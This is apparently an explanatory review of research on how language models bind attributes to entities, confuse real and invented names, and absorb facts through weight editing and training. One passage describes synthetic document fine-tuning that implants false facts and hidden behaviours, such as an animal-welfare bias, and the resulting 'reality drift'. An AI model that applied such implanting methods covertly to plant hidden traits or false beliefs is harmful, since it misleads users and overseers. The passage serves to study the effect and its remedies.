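In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue that the tags mostly record order. They told the model what was in each of seven labelled boxes, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked what one of the boxes contained. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found a direction in the hidden state along which the boxes were arranged in the order the prompt mentioned them, regardless of their labels.

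Moving a box's hidden state along this direction changed the answer. One step made the model say that Box Z contained the stone instead of the coffee, and two steps changed the answer to the map. The steps didn't always match the list, and here the third step gave "map" again and skipped the coat, which was fourth. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models.

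This is consistent with position independence, because an item's order among the items is different from its position in the prompt. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the prompt shifts every later word, but the coffee is still the first item. If the model stores "first" in an item's hidden state when it processes the item, that label will stay with the state when a researcher moves the state elsewhere.

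### Three ways to find the right item

Matching attributes to entities by their order works well for short lists but poorly for long ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on lists of up to 20 groups and found that the models combine three methods, which activation patching can separate.

Suppose the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of the second prompt into the original one, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what the copied state contains:

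| Method | What the copied state indicates | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair containing "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive method is useful when the answer appears in the prompt before the word the question mentions, as when the prompt says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" A model reads from left to right, so its state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", and matching on "tea" wouldn't find "Tim". The model instead seems to build a pointer to "Tim" at an earlier stage.

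The positional method dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues captured this with a simple formula:

score of an item = closeness to the expected position + bonus for a lexical match + bonus for a reflexive match

The first term is a bell curve that gets wider towards the middle of the list, and each bonus goes to a single item. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions averaged 0.95 in similarity to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely, which scored 0.5.

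The mixture also changed as the text got longer. When filler sentences separated the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, lexical matching weakened and the positional signal became vaguer, especially in the first half of the prompt. A model can therefore more easily confuse neighbouring entries in a long document.

### How binding develops in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to find out when tags appear. Each prompt had two pairs followed by a question. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the final "Bob" is the question and the answer is "tall". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens with a new pairing each time, so the models couldn't memorise which tokens went together.

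Their main measure, the flip rate, is how often swapping the tags changes the answer to the other attribute. It was 100% when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute, and 44% when every token had a fixed role in training. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies they tried. The network's design mattered much less, and a plain feed-forward network without attention also reached 100%.

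A model with a low flip rate can still answer correctly. In a related pattern-completion task, some models with low flip rates did well on ordinary test questions but failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles that tokens had played in training. These models had apparently learned how to handle particular tokens instead of a general method.

Training on ordinary text encourages a model to learn both memorized associations and a general method for linking names in the prompt. A model can often predict "Lumet" after "12 Angry Men" without tracking anything in the prompt, because the two appear together so often. That shortcut doesn't work for "20 Angry Men" and "Clara Voss", which require a method that works for any pair of names. These experiments suggest that varied data can teach such a method, but the models were small and did only one task.

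### When binding fails

Similar tags are one source of error. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the two tags with vectors close together, accuracy fell towards 50%, as if the model were choosing between the two people at random. In long lists, neighbouring items have similar positional signals, which fits the near misses in *Mixing Mechanisms*.

Grammar can also make binding difficult. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives this example: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To work out that Bob prepares drinks, a model probably has to link both people to the single word "food", and then both to "drinks". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other capable models struggled with such sentences, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them.

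Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. Using probes, they found that the hidden state held both the current character's trait and the previous character's trait, in two largely separate "slots". The model used the previous character's slot to judge which character came next or whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But it didn't use that slot to answer direct questions such as "What is the tall entity's name?", even though the slot contained the answer.

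Wrong answers can thus occur even when the right information is present. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often this happens in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. In the 14 models that made enough errors to analyse, a probe identified the correct action for about 32% of wrong answers on average, against 12.5% for random guessing. When the researchers asked about a different noun in the same list, the probe's output tended to change accordingly, so it wasn't just picking up the most recent word.

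In about two-thirds of the errors, though, the probe was wrong too. The model may have lost the pairing, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. In a similar test with six pairs, steering each of eight models towards the probe's answer still raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average. But it also made some correct answers wrong, up to 36% of them depending on the model.

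These errors have practical consequences when a model can act. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the right tool every time but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing. One sent an email to the wrong Alex, and another rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. In both cases the agent confused two things that existed, as in the agent tests by Zhu and colleagues, where one item's details ended up attached to another.

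### Real documents with fictitious names

So far, the prompt has been the only source of the pairings, but a prompt can also describe something invented that closely resembles something the model knows. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with fictitious names, numbers and dates, and checked that the names didn't belong to anything real. The structure of the text and the reasoning needed to answer stayed the same.

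All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, and by 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions whose changed answers the models only had to find in the text. If the models had a binding method that worked equally well for any name, unfamiliar names shouldn't have made these questions harder. However, the new names and numbers may have caused difficulties unrelated to binding.

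Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious documents matched the answer for the original document. Such matches should be common if splices caused this drop.

In one of the researchers' examples, a document about the invented country of Velanthor describes a liberation in 1938, a short-lived commonwealth that ended during a war, and a semi-presidential system formed in 1949. This closely follows the history of France, which was liberated in 1944 and adopted its present system in 1958. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was asked how many years separated Velanthor's liberation from the formation of its semi-presidential system. The correct answer is 11, and France's dates would give 14. The model answered 9, an error with no obvious connection to France.

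The low match rate is good evidence that models seldom copy a whole answer from the original when the document contains what they need. It is weaker evidence about splices in general, because the models were instructed to use only the document, "Velanthor" doesn't resemble "France", and the annotators softened some phrases that would have identified the original, such as "the greatest sprinter". A model might also use one remembered date in a calculation and produce an answer that matches neither version.

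In a further test, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The original answer still made up just 2.0% to 3.2% of the four tested models' wrong answers to reasoning questions. This suggests that unfamiliar names weren't the main reason for the low rate, but the test didn't involve invented entities.

MemoReason also includes questions that the document can't answer, which are more like an ordinary question about an invented film. Accuracy on these questions did not change consistently between the real and fictitious versions. The comparison with original answers can't detect splices here, because the correct response to both versions is that the document doesn't give the answer. A useful follow-up would be to check the models' wrong answers for splices, such as giving Velanthor the population of France.

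### Models that correct the text

The other study of prompt and memory, *Harmful Factuality*, found more frequent interference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 Wikipedia passages and asked models to summarise them, rephrase them or answer questions about them. If a passage called Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake rather than silently correct "US" to "Chinese".

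The researchers altered names and other entities in two ways. In the first, they added random noise to an entity's vector and chose the nearest word, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". In the second, they asked a language model for a plausible replacement of the same type. They counted a response as a correction if it contained the original entity but not its replacement.

With the first method, GPT-4o's summaries restored 5.35% of the altered entities. However, 83% of the entities didn't appear in the summaries in either form, so the overall rate understates how often the model corrected an entity when it mentioned one. The last column below gives the rates for only the entities that appeared in at least one form.

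| Altered entities | Restored, out of all | Restored, out of those mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 5.35% | 32% |
| In the first quarter | 11.81% | 41% |
| In the middle half | 2.35% | 31% |
| In the last quarter | 0.97% | 21% |
| Central to the topic | 20.51% | 43% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are much more likely to correct entities near the beginning, but most of that difference arises because summaries leave out later details. GPT-4o's correction rate was twelve times as high for entities in the first quarter as for those in the last, but only about twice as high among the entities it mentioned.

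The second method led to fewer corrections, 2.11% of all altered entities or about 10% of those mentioned, perhaps because its replacements fitted the text better and looked less like mistakes than the noisy ones. Larger models generally made more corrections than smaller ones from the same family. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their correction rates with the first method. MemoReason gave its models a similar instruction, which may partly explain why they so rarely returned the original answers.

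These corrections show that stored facts can override a prompt, but they aren't splices, which keep an invented name and add someone else's facts to it. In the Confucius example, the model reassigns a true attribute to the person it belongs to. If a passage credits Bohr with Einstein's work and the model writes "Einstein", it changes the name to fit the facts.

The same tendency could still attach a real fact to an invented film. Suppose a prompt includes the claim that Clara Voss directed "20 Angry Men". A model might treat this as a mistake about "12 Angry Men" and replace Voss with Lumet, but leave the title unchanged. Li and colleagues didn't test invented entities, so it's unknown how often this happens.

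### Prompt mix-ups and splices from memory

A model can make a binding error only when the prompt contains attributes it could assign to the wrong entity. When a user asks only who directed "20 Angry Men", the prompt names no director for the model to tag, so Lumet's name has to come from the weights.

An experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* supports this distinction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer to "cod" into a prompt that didn't mention cod, and the model didn't answer "cod". It did answer "cod" when they copied the hidden state from the next layer, after the model had retrieved the word itself. The pointer seems able to retrieve a word only from the prompt, not from memory.

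The two kinds of confusion also appear to follow different patterns. Prompt tags mainly reflect order, so a model tends to confuse neighbours on a list even when their names are nothing alike. A splice from memory should depend on how closely the invented name resembles the donor's. Similar vectors may cause both errors, but evidence about one kind of vector doesn't show how the other behaves.

A web search could put Lumet's name in the prompt by returning a page about "12 Angry Men", and a binding error could then attach his name to the invented film. The near-identical titles might also make lexical matching less reliable. The binding experiments described here used clearly different names, such as Ann and Tim, so they don't show how much a similar title would matter.

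A researcher could test whether a wrong answer comes from the prompt or from memory by describing both films in one prompt and giving each a made-up director, such as Clara Voss for "20 Angry Men" and Paul Arden for "12 Angry Men". If the model says that Arden directed "20 Angry Men", it has confused the two films in the prompt, and if it says Lumet, it has drawn on memory. Repeating the test with an invented title unlike any real one would show whether the resemblance matters. Swapping the two films' tags should change answers taken from the prompt but not those taken from memory.

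## What editing and implanting facts shows about where they attach

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it outputs a chosen fact. This is useful for studying splices because the researcher chooses the donor's fact. Suppose a researcher edits a model to answer that Clara Voss, a made-up director, made "12 Angry Men". If the model then also names Voss as the director of "20 Angry Men", an invented title, the edit must have affected that answer through weights or retrieval steps that the two titles share, since Voss is not a famous director whose name the model might produce anyway.

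The researcher would still have to ask about other titles, since a clumsy edit might make the model name Voss for every film.

### How ROME writes a fact

After their causal tracing of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that treats part of a middle MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The first half of the layer converts the hidden state into a key *k*. A matrix *W* converts the key into a value *Wk*, which the model adds to the hidden state.

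To find the key for "12 Angry Men", written *k\**, ROME runs the model on the title after each of 50 short random passages and averages the keys at "Men". It then searches for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Clara Voss" when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages values that would change how the model completes "12 Angry Men is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that *k\** retrieves *v\** exactly and other stored pairs change as little as possible:

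Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

*C* is the covariance of keys (without subtracting their mean), estimated from Wikipedia text. It shows which directions are most common in ordinary keys, and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ makes the edit depend less on them.

Multiplying the new matrix by the key *k'* of some other name shows how far the edit reaches that name:

Ŵk' − Wk' = r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k') / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

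A name receives the whole change when *r* = 1 and none of it when *r* = 0. As in the film calculation, the share it receives depends only on the overlap between keys.

On a test with 10,000 facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the statements it edited from 22.2% to 99.8%.

### What the formula predicts for a similar name

Suppose again that each title's key is an equal mixture of three word vectors. With one coordinate each for "12", "20", "Angry" and "Men", the keys are

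k\* = (1, 0, 1, 1)/√3 for "12 Angry Men"

k' = (0, 1, 1, 1)/√3 for "20 Angry Men"

Suppose also that *C* has one number for each word, measuring how heavily ordinary keys use that word's direction, and zeros elsewhere. If all four numbers are equal, *r* is 2/3.

Suppose that before the edit, the real title gives Lumet 4 points and the invented title gives Lumet two-thirds of that, or 2.67. When the key is *k\**, the edit moves 4 points from Lumet to Voss. For the invented title, it moves 4*r* points.

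| How heavily ordinary keys use each word | r | Points for Voss | Points for Lumet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four words equally | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| "Angry" and "Men" four times as heavily as the numbers | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| "12" four times as heavily as the other words | 0.89 | 3.56 | −0.89 |

In the second row, the words the titles share are common, so they count for less and the edit only brings Voss level with Lumet. In the third row, the titles differ in the common word, and most of the edit carries over.

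A researcher can read real keys from the model and calculate *r* before making any edit, even though these keys are not simple sums of word vectors. After the edit, Voss's score for an invented title should rise with *r* and stay near its old level if the title is unlike the real one.

Edits may rely heavily on a small part of a name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that an edit linking the actress Danielle Darrieux to "English" mainly connected the token "Darrieux" to the answer. The words in between had little effect, and the model answered "English" regardless of whether the editing sentence or the test question used "is" or "is not". The model might therefore also link an invented person with the surname Darrieux to English, although the paper doesn't report testing this.

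### Where edited facts leak

Most studies of leakage test models on other real things. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,683 facts and GPT-J. In its running example, an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. The table shows how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one.

| Test after the edit | Unedited model | After ROME |
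|---|---|---|
| A different fact about the same subject, such as the tower's colour | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| A different subject, such as the Louvre, with the edited sentence placed first | 62.0% | 30.4% |
| A different subject on its own | 82.4% | 79.5% |

After ROME edits, the edited answer had an average probability of 48.4% on questions about other facts about the same subject, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York might complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". The edit had strongly linked New York to the tower, largely regardless of what the question asked.

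When the edited sentence came before a question about another subject, the edited answer averaged 24.9% and the true one 10.5%. Some of this effect must come from the prompt, which contains the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in New York. Even the unedited model ranked the true answer above the edited one only 62.0% of the time on this test.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the damage to attention. They copied outputs from the edited model into the unedited one, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, out of a total drop of 5.26. Copying attention outputs from later layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The edited answer tended to be more probable when the edit had changed the final token's attention more, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on the two tests. The clearest problem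 was that a few heads attended far too much to the last token of the edited name.

Wang and colleagues call this attention drift. To check that it caused errors, they put the unedited model's attention weights back into ten consecutive layers. The edited answer's probability fell by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other.

The remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, finds the heads whose attention to the name changes most during the edit and penalises those changes. Across five models and five editing methods, it improved scores on the two tests by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, while edits succeeded only 0.19% less often.

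Attention drift occurs only when the prompt contains the edited name. A question about "20 Angry Men" alone doesn't mention "12 Angry Men", so the test closest to a splice is the last row of the table, where ROME did little harm. But that test includes the Louvre because it shares the Eiffel Tower's true location, not because the names are alike. The ROME formula predicts little leakage between names this different, so the result is almost no evidence about a title that differs by one number.

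The usual tests can also miss smaller leaks. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) found that CounterFact, the standard set of false facts for testing edits, did not show how much ROME and a related method, MEMIT, disturbed other facts. The paper adds a measure that compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after the edit. Such a measure would matter for an invented title, because an edit could raise the probability of Voss from almost zero to 10% while Lumet remained the top answer.

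### Several edits to one name

Editing the same name twice tests the role of keys more directly. If someone changes James's team and then his nationality, ROME uses nearly the same key both times, so *r* is close to 1. For the second edit, ROME chooses a value that gives the new nationality, and the formula makes the shared key retrieve that value, but this step does not explicitly preserve the new team.

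Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found this kind of interference. They needed new data because CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Their dataset has 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, or about 4.9 each.

In one test, researchers made a series of edits and checked whether the first still worked at the end. The first edit survived much less often if the last one was about the same subject. ROME, MEMIT and the similar method PMET all had this problem. Three other kinds of editing were less affected by whether the subjects matched, but were also less effective in general.

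Duan and colleagues then used MEMIT to make pairs of edits in GPT-J and compared the keys. When both edits concerned the same subject, the keys pointed in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity was near 1), and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

This supports the idea that the key determines what an edit disturbs. However, two edits about James also share everything else the model represents about James, so the comparison doesn't isolate the key. It also contrasts identical names with different ones, while "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" partly match.

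Interference can also occur between different subjects. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows mathematically that the damage a long series of edits does to other facts depends on how much the directions in which the model stores facts overlap. The paper found overlap in every model it examined. The overlap values centred on zero with heavy tails, so most pairs of facts barely interfered but a few interfered strongly. Facts about subjects with near-identical names are obvious candidates for those few. Overlap also decreased with model size, following a scaling law, and the paper therefore recommends larger, sparser models for editing. If the same holds for splices, larger models should confuse similar titles less, but Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing got worse with size.

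### Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

ROME's success looks like confirmation that the edited layer is where the model keeps the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to the right answer. They then edited the same facts at different layers and scored each edit as

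rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. A perfect edit scores 1.

Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict how well an edit there would work, though it should have if edits replaced facts where they were stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, while tracing placed many facts well outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

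Hase and colleagues tried to recover the connection by changing the task. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the answer it had given when noise obscured the name. Tracing still added little. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy name, which is nearly the same task as tracing, but even there it explained only about another 3% of the variation.

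Hase and colleagues offer two of several replies to this objection. First, tracing and editing may measure different things, namely which hidden states carry a fact and where a change can override it. A strong edit in one layer might outweigh information that the model gathers over five or ten others. Second, tracing correctly identified the last token of the name as important, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

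Meng and colleagues had also anticipated part of the result. They suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. That would explain why edits to many layers work, but it would also mean that a successful edit doesn't show which layer the model originally used.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) take the objection further and conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In a case where the evidence for one location had looked strong, they found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model.

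A leakage test for splices doesn't depend on finding the right layer. If Voss's name spreads to "20 Angry Men" but not to unrelated titles, the model treats the two titles alike at some point after the edit. But the dispute limits what the test can show about Lumet's name, which the model learned in training. The two titles might have similar keys at layer 6 and quite different ones at the layer that normally supplies Lumet's name. Repeating the edit at several layers would show how much the choice of layer matters.

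Edited facts may also work differently from facts learned in the ordinary way. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) treats over-attention as what makes edits work, whereas Wang and colleagues had treated it as a side effect. A single sparse mask, fitted to a small set of edited facts and applied to the model, restored the original answers for more than 80% of those edits and about 70% of other edits. If each edit had replaced one stored fact with another, the same mask shouldn't have undone so many. The paper concludes that current editing methods may suppress old facts without removing them.

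Conversations with edited models also suggest that old facts survive editing. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, used MEMIT to make 50 successful edits to Llama 2 7B, one at a time, and had GPT-4 chat with each edited model about related topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model returned to its original answer. In another 22%, it retracted the new answer without settling on either. It also called a real person or thing fictional in 16%, once describing the actress Ellie Kemper as a fictional character. This is the reverse of treating an invented entity as real, and it shows that an edit can change which things a model treats as real, as well as the fact it targets.

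Edited facts are also poorly connected to the rest of what a model knows. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, taught Qwen3-32B updates such as a fictional new chief executive of McDonald's called Robert Sterling. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new fact 90.3% of the time when the question used the original wording, but only 37.7% when it was reworded. The model correctly answered 3.0% of questions that required the fact as a step in reasoning, such as "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?" Training on questions of this kind raised that figure to 93.8%. All these scores are for answers given without written reasoning.

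A shallow edit could therefore fail to reach "20 Angry Men" even if a fact learned from many documents would. Training a model on text more closely imitates how it learned about Lumet.

### Facts learned from ordinary text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied what else changes when a model learns one new text. They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranging from true statements to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and said people associate joy with the colour vermilion.

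They inserted each text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data, then asked the model to complete unrelated sentences. After learning the text about joy, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also began using the word for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it by

priming score = average of [probability of the keyword after training / probability before]

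over test sentences on the same theme. The score is a ratio, so it can be large even when the keyword remains unlikely. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a score of 100.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model had given the keyword in the new text. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little priming above that level. The pattern held in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and in Llama. It was already clear after a model had trained on a text three times, with 20 batches between showings.

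Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise causes priming by rewriting the texts that had caused the most priming. The new versions introduced the odd idea gradually, which made the keyword less surprising. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of changes to the weights reduced median priming by 96%. The researchers don't know why priming happens or why this remedy works. Priming grew as PaLM 2 memorised the text, but priming and memorisation didn't rise together in Gemma and Llama.

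Vermilion spread to sand, skin and polluted water because the sentences needed a colour to complete them, not because the names of these things resemble "joy". In effect, vermilion had become the model's new typical guess for a colour. Priming was much weaker when the sentence needed something else, such as a country.

This complicates the Voss experiment. Most models would give "Clara Voss" a low probability after "12 Angry Men was directed by", so learning the sentence should cause strong priming. The model might then name Voss for "20 Angry Men" just because the question is about a director. The experiment would show a splice only if Voss became more likely for "20 Angry Men" than for invented titles that don't resemble the real one.

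### Training that makes invented things seem real

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a stronger way to implant a fact. Researchers have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them. Many of these claims involve things that don't exist, so the method can also show what a model learns from text that presents such things as real.

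*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* checked whether such training affects invented entities that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then asked each copy whether various things were real or fictional and began its answer with "It is". From the next word, they calculated

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

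and averaged it over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. The test used 24 invented entities, each with a real match of the same type. Orrenite, an invented mineral, was paired with olivine, and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average *p* for the real entities minus the average for the invented ones.

| Model | Real entities | Invented entities | Separation |
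|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Almost all the change was in how the models judged invented things. The models trained on one fact still recognised real things, but gave invented ones an average probability of 0.343 of being real. The probability for famous fiction rose less, from 0.002 to 0.063, perhaps because a model has learned that Hogwarts is fictional but nothing about orrenite.

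The prompt-conditioned model was trained on documents about 1,025 facts, with each document preceded by a special tag containing the relevant fact. Researchers can then put a new false fact in the tag, and the model will treat it as true. The tag may have helped preserve the model's ability to tell true from false, because it accounted for the strange text that followed. But the model was also trained on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, which could have helped too.

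Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found the same effect, which they call reality drift, in larger models. They trained models on documents describing hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards animal welfare. In Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and made-up entities fell from 87.4 to 31.4 percentage points. The model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%.

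Their remedy, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model:

grafted model = chat model + (trained base model − base model)

Grafting kept a separation of 69.7 points and installed belief in the documents' own invented entities at least as strongly. Nutter and colleagues think that ordinary synthetic training interferes with what the model learned in chat training. Without grafting, putting a tag before each document reduced belief in unrelated made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the intended behaviour.

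In the direct questions, invented things had become more believable. A probe trained to recognise true statements found a larger change in real things, which had become less distinct internally. The probe's average for real entities fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. It is therefore unclear whether the training weakens a familiarity signal or changes how the model uses it.

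Reality drift concerns whether a model accepts an invented thing as real. The tests don't cover the thing's attributes, so they can't show whether a model that accepts the Ondari River would give it the length or course of the Irrawaddy. One pair is close to the film example, since the invented bird "Lophura brennae" shares its first word with its real match, the silver pheasant *Lophura nycthemera*. But Sutradhar and Roger report only averages and don't ask where the bird lives.

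A few of the longer published answers contain real details. Given a false fact about the "Steinmann thermal compression effect", a prompt-conditioned version of OLMo 2 7B attributed the effect to a Hermann Steinmann in 1909. The same answer correctly gives 1909 as the year Andrija Mohorovičić identified the boundary between the Earth's crust and mantle. The invented effect supposedly deepens that boundary, so the year may well come from the real discovery. But the model had just written that date and may have copied it from its own text.

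In another answer, a Llama 3.1 8B model credited the invented "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" to Gustav Cassel, a real Swedish economist and contemporary of Knut Wicksell. This looks more like a name guessed from the right field, since many economists would fit equally well. Nobody has traced the details in these answers to their sources.

### The experiment nobody has reported

No published study appears to have edited a fact about a real entity and then asked about an invented one with a similar name. The closest is the Bergadena experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, which measured interference in the opposite direction.

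The experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would choose a few hundred well-known films, give each a made-up director, and ask the edited model about four kinds of title:

- a misspelling of the real title, such as "12 Angri Men", for which the made-up director is a reasonable answer
- an invented title close to the real one, such as "20 Angry Men"
- an invented title that shares no words with it
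- other real films, whose directors shouldn't change

The third group would show how often the edit makes the model name the new director regardless of the film. If the model named that director much more often for the second group, the difference would measure how far the planted fact had spread because the titles were similar. Calculating *r* for each title beforehand would also test the ROME formula. Repeating the experiment with synthetic documents would show whether facts learned from text spread in the same way.

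Invented donors would avoid competition from facts the model has already learned. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has a suitable collection of 24,530 entities from imaginary events between 2030 and 2035. One of them, Typhoon Kael, strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots. A researcher could teach a model about Kael, then ask for the wind speed of "Typhoon Kaels", a name that appears nowhere in the training data. Zheng and colleagues also train models to prefer abstaining over inventing an answer when an entity is unknown, so the same test could show whether that training still works when the unknown name is almost identical to a known one.

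With a real donor, the model might still answer "Lumet" for "20 Angry Men", rather than naming Voss or nobody. That would mean the edit had changed the answer for "12 Angry Men" but not for "20 Angry Men". The model would then be getting from the invented title to Lumet's name by a route that the edit had missed, and patching hidden states from the unedited model could help to find it.

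## Detecting the error inside the model before it answers

If a detector inside the model could catch it attaching real facts to something that doesn't exist, the system could withhold the answer, search the web or ask which film the user meant. Most such detectors are probes, and what they can detect depends on when they read the hidden state. Take the question "For the film 20 Angry Men, who was the director?" At "Men", a probe can detect whether the title is familiar, but the model hasn't yet processed the request for a director. At the question mark, the hidden state can also reflect that request. After the model writes "Sidney", a probe can assess that specific answer, but the model has already started answering.

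### At the end of the name

According to Brzezinka, the closest precursor to the recent work is Gottesman and Geva (2024). They trained probes to predict how accurately a model would answer questions about an entity, using the model's hidden states for that entity before it generated any text.

This kind of probe could fail on exactly the names that cause splices. If the hidden state at "Men" contains facts about "12 Angry Men", the probe may give the invented title a high score because the state resembles that of a well-learned film.

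Spelling is another problem, because an unusual string of tokens can disturb a model's activity whether or not the model knows anything about the entity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, took readings from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, at the end of the name and at the end of the question. The readings at the name separated famous from invented entities slightly better, but the effect of spelling should be strongest there, so Brzezinka used the end of the question for the main results.

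### Familiarity and reliability at the end of the question

The Bielik study covered four models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and four kinds of entity: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each kind, Brzezinka wrote one-sentence questions about 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones.

One of the detectors measures how widely activity spreads across the neurons of an MLP layer. It converts each neuron's activity *a* into a share of the total:

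pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

It then adds up the squares of these shares. If 100 neurons are equally active, the result is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, and if only ten are, it is 0.1. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, which rises as activity spreads out. He expected activity to be more concentrated for familiar names. For comparison, he trained ordinary probes on the hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs for athletes across the four models.

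| Names compared | Spread of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 | 0.998–1.00 |
| Obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

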